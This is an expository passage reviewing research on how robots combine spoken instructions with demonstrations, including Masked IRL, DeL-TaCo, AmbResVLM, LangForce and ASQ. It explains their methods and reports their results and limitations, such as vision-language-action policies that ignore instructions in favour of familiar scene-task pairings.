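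### Using the sentence to hide things

An earlier method, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2024 as language-guided abstraction, used the sentence to decide what the robot would see. Software first turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions. A language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, then selects the objects on the list that are relevant to the request. The software produces an image that shows only those objects, and behavioural cloning trains a policy on such images without giving it the sentence.

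The sentence specifies which object to use, and the demonstration shows what is hard to put into words, such as how far to rotate it. In simulated tasks with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, the method needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary cloning. It also worked better when the target changed colour or a distractor appeared. Eighteen people who chose the relevant features by hand got similar results but took much longer, because a description such as "something to drink water out of" covers many objects.

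The simulator supplied exact outlines and names for the objects, which a real camera doesn't. On the real robot dog, most failures came from captioning errors. Deleting objects from an image is also a crude way to express relevance. An image can show or hide a laptop, but "keep your distance from it" concerns the cup's position relative to the laptop, which Peng and colleagues say is difficult to capture this way.

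### Masked IRL

Masked IRL applies the same idea to rewards, but discourages the use of irrelevant details instead of deleting them. A robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each moment: twelve for the position and rotation of the robot's hand, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

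The method first uses GPT-5 to clarify the instruction. The model receives the person's sentence, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and has to explain how the paths differ. If the person said "Stay away" and the demonstrated path goes wide around the laptop, the clarified instruction is "Stay away from the laptop". If the path avoids two objects, the model can return two instructions.

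GPT-4o then reads the clarified instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the laptop, an accurate mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop. The mask $m$ enters the training of the reward $r$ through a second term:

$$L = L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|.$$

The first term makes the demonstrated paths probable. In the second term, $\ell$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$th number. If the person's position doesn't matter, changing it should leave the reward unchanged, and any change in the reward counts as an error. The robot then picks the path with the highest learned reward.

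The mask can rule out a reward that depends on the person's position, but it cannot make the reward depend on the laptop. That dependence has to come from the instruction, which is also an input to the reward network. Hwang and colleagues train one network on many preferences so that it can learn how "stay away from" affects a reward.

Hwang and colleagues tested Masked IRL on simulated people who cared about up to five things: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each could be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences. The score was the share of path pairs in which the learned reward was higher for the right path. On average, a method that used the sentence only as an input needed 4.7 times as much data to match Masked IRL.

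Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, because one wrong zero permanently removes information. The softer penalty lets strong evidence from the demonstrations outweigh a mistake in the mask.

The results also held on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding the arm by hand. When the learned reward was used to choose among recorded paths, the shortfall from the best path was 44.8 per cent smaller than with the method without masks. With perfect masks, it was 59.4 per cent smaller.

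In these tests, the instruction mentioned everything the simulated person cared about, but real people leave out what they take for granted. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" also wants the coffee to stay in the mug, but a literal mask would mark the mug's angle as irrelevant. Training would then make the reward less sensitive to spills.

### When the instruction is vague

In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues shortened the instructions, either leaving out the object ("Stay close") or keeping only the object ("Table"). The test covered six preferences, staying close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person, with ten demonstrations for each preference.

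GPT-5's suggestions included the right clarification 76.4 per cent of the time, and it usually made only one suggestion. Guessing would succeed about 42 per cent of the time, since "Stay close" leaves three possible objects and "Table" leaves two possible directions. The next table shows how clarification affected the masks. Precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked, and F1 combines the two.

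| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Given a vague instruction, the model erred on the side of marking too much as relevant, and nearly half of what it marked was irrelevant. Clarifying the instruction removed much of this excess. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4 per cent higher than the unmasked method with vague ones. That figure is somewhat inflated because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a robot in someone's kitchen couldn't identify.

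The comparison with the shortest path also doesn't help when the person took the shortest path, as in the coffee example. The language model has no difference to explain, so "stay away" would remain vague, even though the person may have meant the laptop.

### When each source leaves something out

In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) tested whether a sentence and a demonstration can each supply information the other lacks. Their system, DeL-TaCo, gives a policy both at once. A simulated arm has to put one of three objects into one of two containers. A demonstration might show a cup going into a red container at the front left. If the containers are somewhere else in the next scene, the robot can't tell from the demonstration alone whether to use the red one, the front one or the left one. The sentence can specify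 which.

Yu and Mooney trained the policy on 198 tasks and tested it on 102 others, using one demonstration and one sentence per task. In one test, only the demonstration was ambiguous. In another, the scene also contained two identical objects, and only the demonstration showed which one to take. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| What remained open | Sentence alone | Demonstration alone | Both |
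|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: the container. Sentence: nothing | 17.1 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| Demonstration: the container. Sentence: which of two identical objects | 18.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |

The demonstration and sentence together did best in both tests. In the second, they scored only 3 points higher than the demonstration alone, and results varied by 3 to 4 points between training runs. Success rates in the second test were higher overall, perhaps because the pair of identical objects revealed that the target was one of them.

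All these figures are low, mainly because the test tasks used names, colours and shapes that the policy had not seen in training, rather than because of ambiguity. The policy often couldn't use even a clear instruction. In the first test the sentence described the task completely, yet a policy with only the sentence succeeded 17.1 per cent of the time, about as often as picking an object and a container at random would (one time in six). When all the objects were familiar and only the colour and shape words were new, the sentence alone (25.4 per cent) did better than the demonstration alone (20.0), and both together reached 31.6.

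Yu and Mooney also estimated how many demonstrations a sentence can replace. They trained the demonstration-only policy further on each test task, and it needed about 50 extra demonstrations per task to match the policy that had one demonstration and one sentence. An ideal learner would need far fewer, because the containers moved between demonstrations, and a handful of scenes would show whether colour or position mattered. The figure of 50 therefore reflects how slowly this network learns as well as how much information a sentence adds.

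Performance also depends on how the system combines the demonstration with the sentence. An earlier method, BC-Z, trains the network that reads demonstrations to produce the same code as the matching sentence. A demonstration therefore adds little to the sentence, and in Yu and Mooney's version of the method, demonstrations led to success only 6.7 per cent of the time. DeL-TaCo only requires a demonstration's code to be closer to its own sentence than to other sentences, so the code can include details the sentence omits.

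### Asking what the person meant

A robot can also deal with a vague instruction by asking a question. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) describes AmbResVLM, a vision-language model that compares an instruction with the camera image. It lists the objects the instruction refers to and determines whether the instruction is ambiguous in this scene. If it is, the model generates a question and uses the answer to find the right object. A separate policy, trained on five demonstrations, carries out the movement.

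On three tasks with a real arm, such as putting a cup on a tray, average success was 97.1 per cent, up from 69.6 per cent for a comparison system that doesn't use language. The comparison system finds the object that looks most like the one in the demonstrations. In a quarter of the trials, the person wanted a different object, such as a yellow cup when the demonstrations had used a blue one, and the blue cup was still on the table. The comparison system couldn't take the word "yellow" as input, and its success in these trials was 0, 0 and 30 per cent on the three tasks. Without these trials, the averages are 97.2 and 89.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from being able to name an object, which doesn't require a question.

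AmbResVLM is also poor at judging when to ask for clarification. On photographs of real rooms, it flagged 78 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, but 52 per cent of the instructions it flagged were clear. Its F1 score was 0.59, while a robot that asked every time would score about 0.67, because about half of the instructions were ambiguous. After getting an answer, the model identified the right objects in 75 per cent of cases.

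### Policies that never needed the words

A clearer sentence doesn't help if the policy doesn't respond to sentences. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a vision-language-action model on recordings of a humanoid robot at a table, one with the instructions and one without. On 24 simulated tasks, the version that never received instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, and the version that did succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time.

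The version without instructions could infer the tasks from the scenes, because an operator who collects robot data usually repeats one task in one setting. A can beside an open drawer, for example, always means "put the can in the drawer and close it". On the part of a second benchmark, LIBERO, where each scene goes with one task involving a particular object, the version without instructions reached 99.6 per cent, against 98.8 with instructions. On the part where the same bowls, stove and drawer are used for several tasks, it reached 9.8 per cent, against 97.4 with instructions.

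Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on how much the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ can have in common once the robot has seen the scene $v$:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. It is two bits if four instructions are equally likely in a scene, and zero if only one ever occurs. When it is zero, reading the instruction cannot improve the prediction of any action in the training data. A policy can then get a perfect score without connecting words to objects, much as the driving network could brake at the right times without detecting pedestrians. The recordings fit "follow the instruction" and "do what people usually do here" equally well.

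The 44.6 per cent shows only that the benchmark doesn't require language. A policy trained with instructions might still have learned to use them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They took three models trained with instructions and either removed the instruction or replaced it with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. The table shows success rates in per cent.

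| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed the new instruction and usually did the task it had practised in that scene instead. Some of the failures were due to lack of skill, since the models had seldom or never practised the new tasks there. But in one set of tests, removing the old target object raised average success with the same new instructions from 20 to 40 per cent, so the models could do some of these tasks but had been reaching for the familiar object.

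A model can also respond to a word without understanding it. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model GR00T-N1.6 had to choose between a red and a blue target, one above the other, in arrangements that broke the pairings of colour and position it had learned. It followed every instruction that named a position but only 5 per cent of those that named a colour, where guessing would give 50. The model was using the instruction, but it took "red" to mean "move down", which had fit its training, even when the lower target was blue.

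The most direct remedy, which Lian and colleagues recommend, is to record several tasks in every scene, so that the model needs the words to tell which task is meant. For existing recordings, they train the model simultaneously with and without the instruction, and reward it when its internal representation of the action helps to predict the instruction better than the scene alone does. This raised success from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent in simulated scenes unlike those in training, and from 59.2 to 80.8 per cent on a real arm choosing among four vegetables.

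Fang and colleagues leave the original model as it is and exaggerate the effect of the words. Their method compares the action $a_{\text{with}}$ that a model proposes with the instruction and the action $a_{\text{without}}$ that a model proposes from the image alone, then uses

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

Setting $\omega$ above one pushes the robot further in the direction the instruction suggests. Doing this with a separately trained image-only model raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent. Raising $\omega$ has no effect if the instruction doesn't change the proposed action.

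### A robot that names what it is unsure of

So far the person has chosen what to say, but ASQ, a method from Merker and colleagues, lets the robot choose the topic. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup tilts by 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 degrees and passes the laptop at 12, 40, 25, 55 and 18 centimetres. The person was evidently controlling the tilt but not the distance, so the robot should ask about the distance.

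The same amount of variation can be large for one feature and small for another, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when they don't. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and picks the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about, such as the distance to a fork.

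The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns the reward, it relies on the original demonstrations for tilt and the new ones for distance to the laptop. Otherwise, because a person concentrating on the laptop may hold the cup less carefully, the robot could wrongly conclude that tilt no longer matters.

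In simulation, up to five such demonstrations generally improved the reward more than demonstrations about randomly chosen features did. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm that either said nothing, showed the path it would currently take, or named the neglected feature. The learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and got slightly worse in the other two conditions, by 0.018 and 0.016. The worst and best test paths are one point apart on this scale.

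The improvement depended on the weighting. Without it, the reward also got worse by 0.017 when the robot named the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. But the weighting is justified only if there is information about what the person was attending to, and naming the feature provides it. People who heard the name reported concentrating on that feature in 23 of 24 cases. Those who watched the robot's path often misjudged what the robot had got wrong.

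The participants didn't find the explanations less work, and only five of the 12 preferred them. Another five preferred seeing the robot's path, because it gave them something concrete to correct. The study didn't test whether the robot can find the neglected feature in real demonstrations, since the experimenters always supplied the right one. All the participants were told to keep away from the laptop, so none of them could answer that the laptop didn't matter.

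Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all, so that a person who doesn't care about it needn't demonstrate it. The robot would still have to identify which feature to ask about. In the coffee example, the person always takes the near edge and the laptop always stands at the far one, so the distance between them hardly varies. ASQ would treat that as a sign of careful control and would probably not ask about the laptop.
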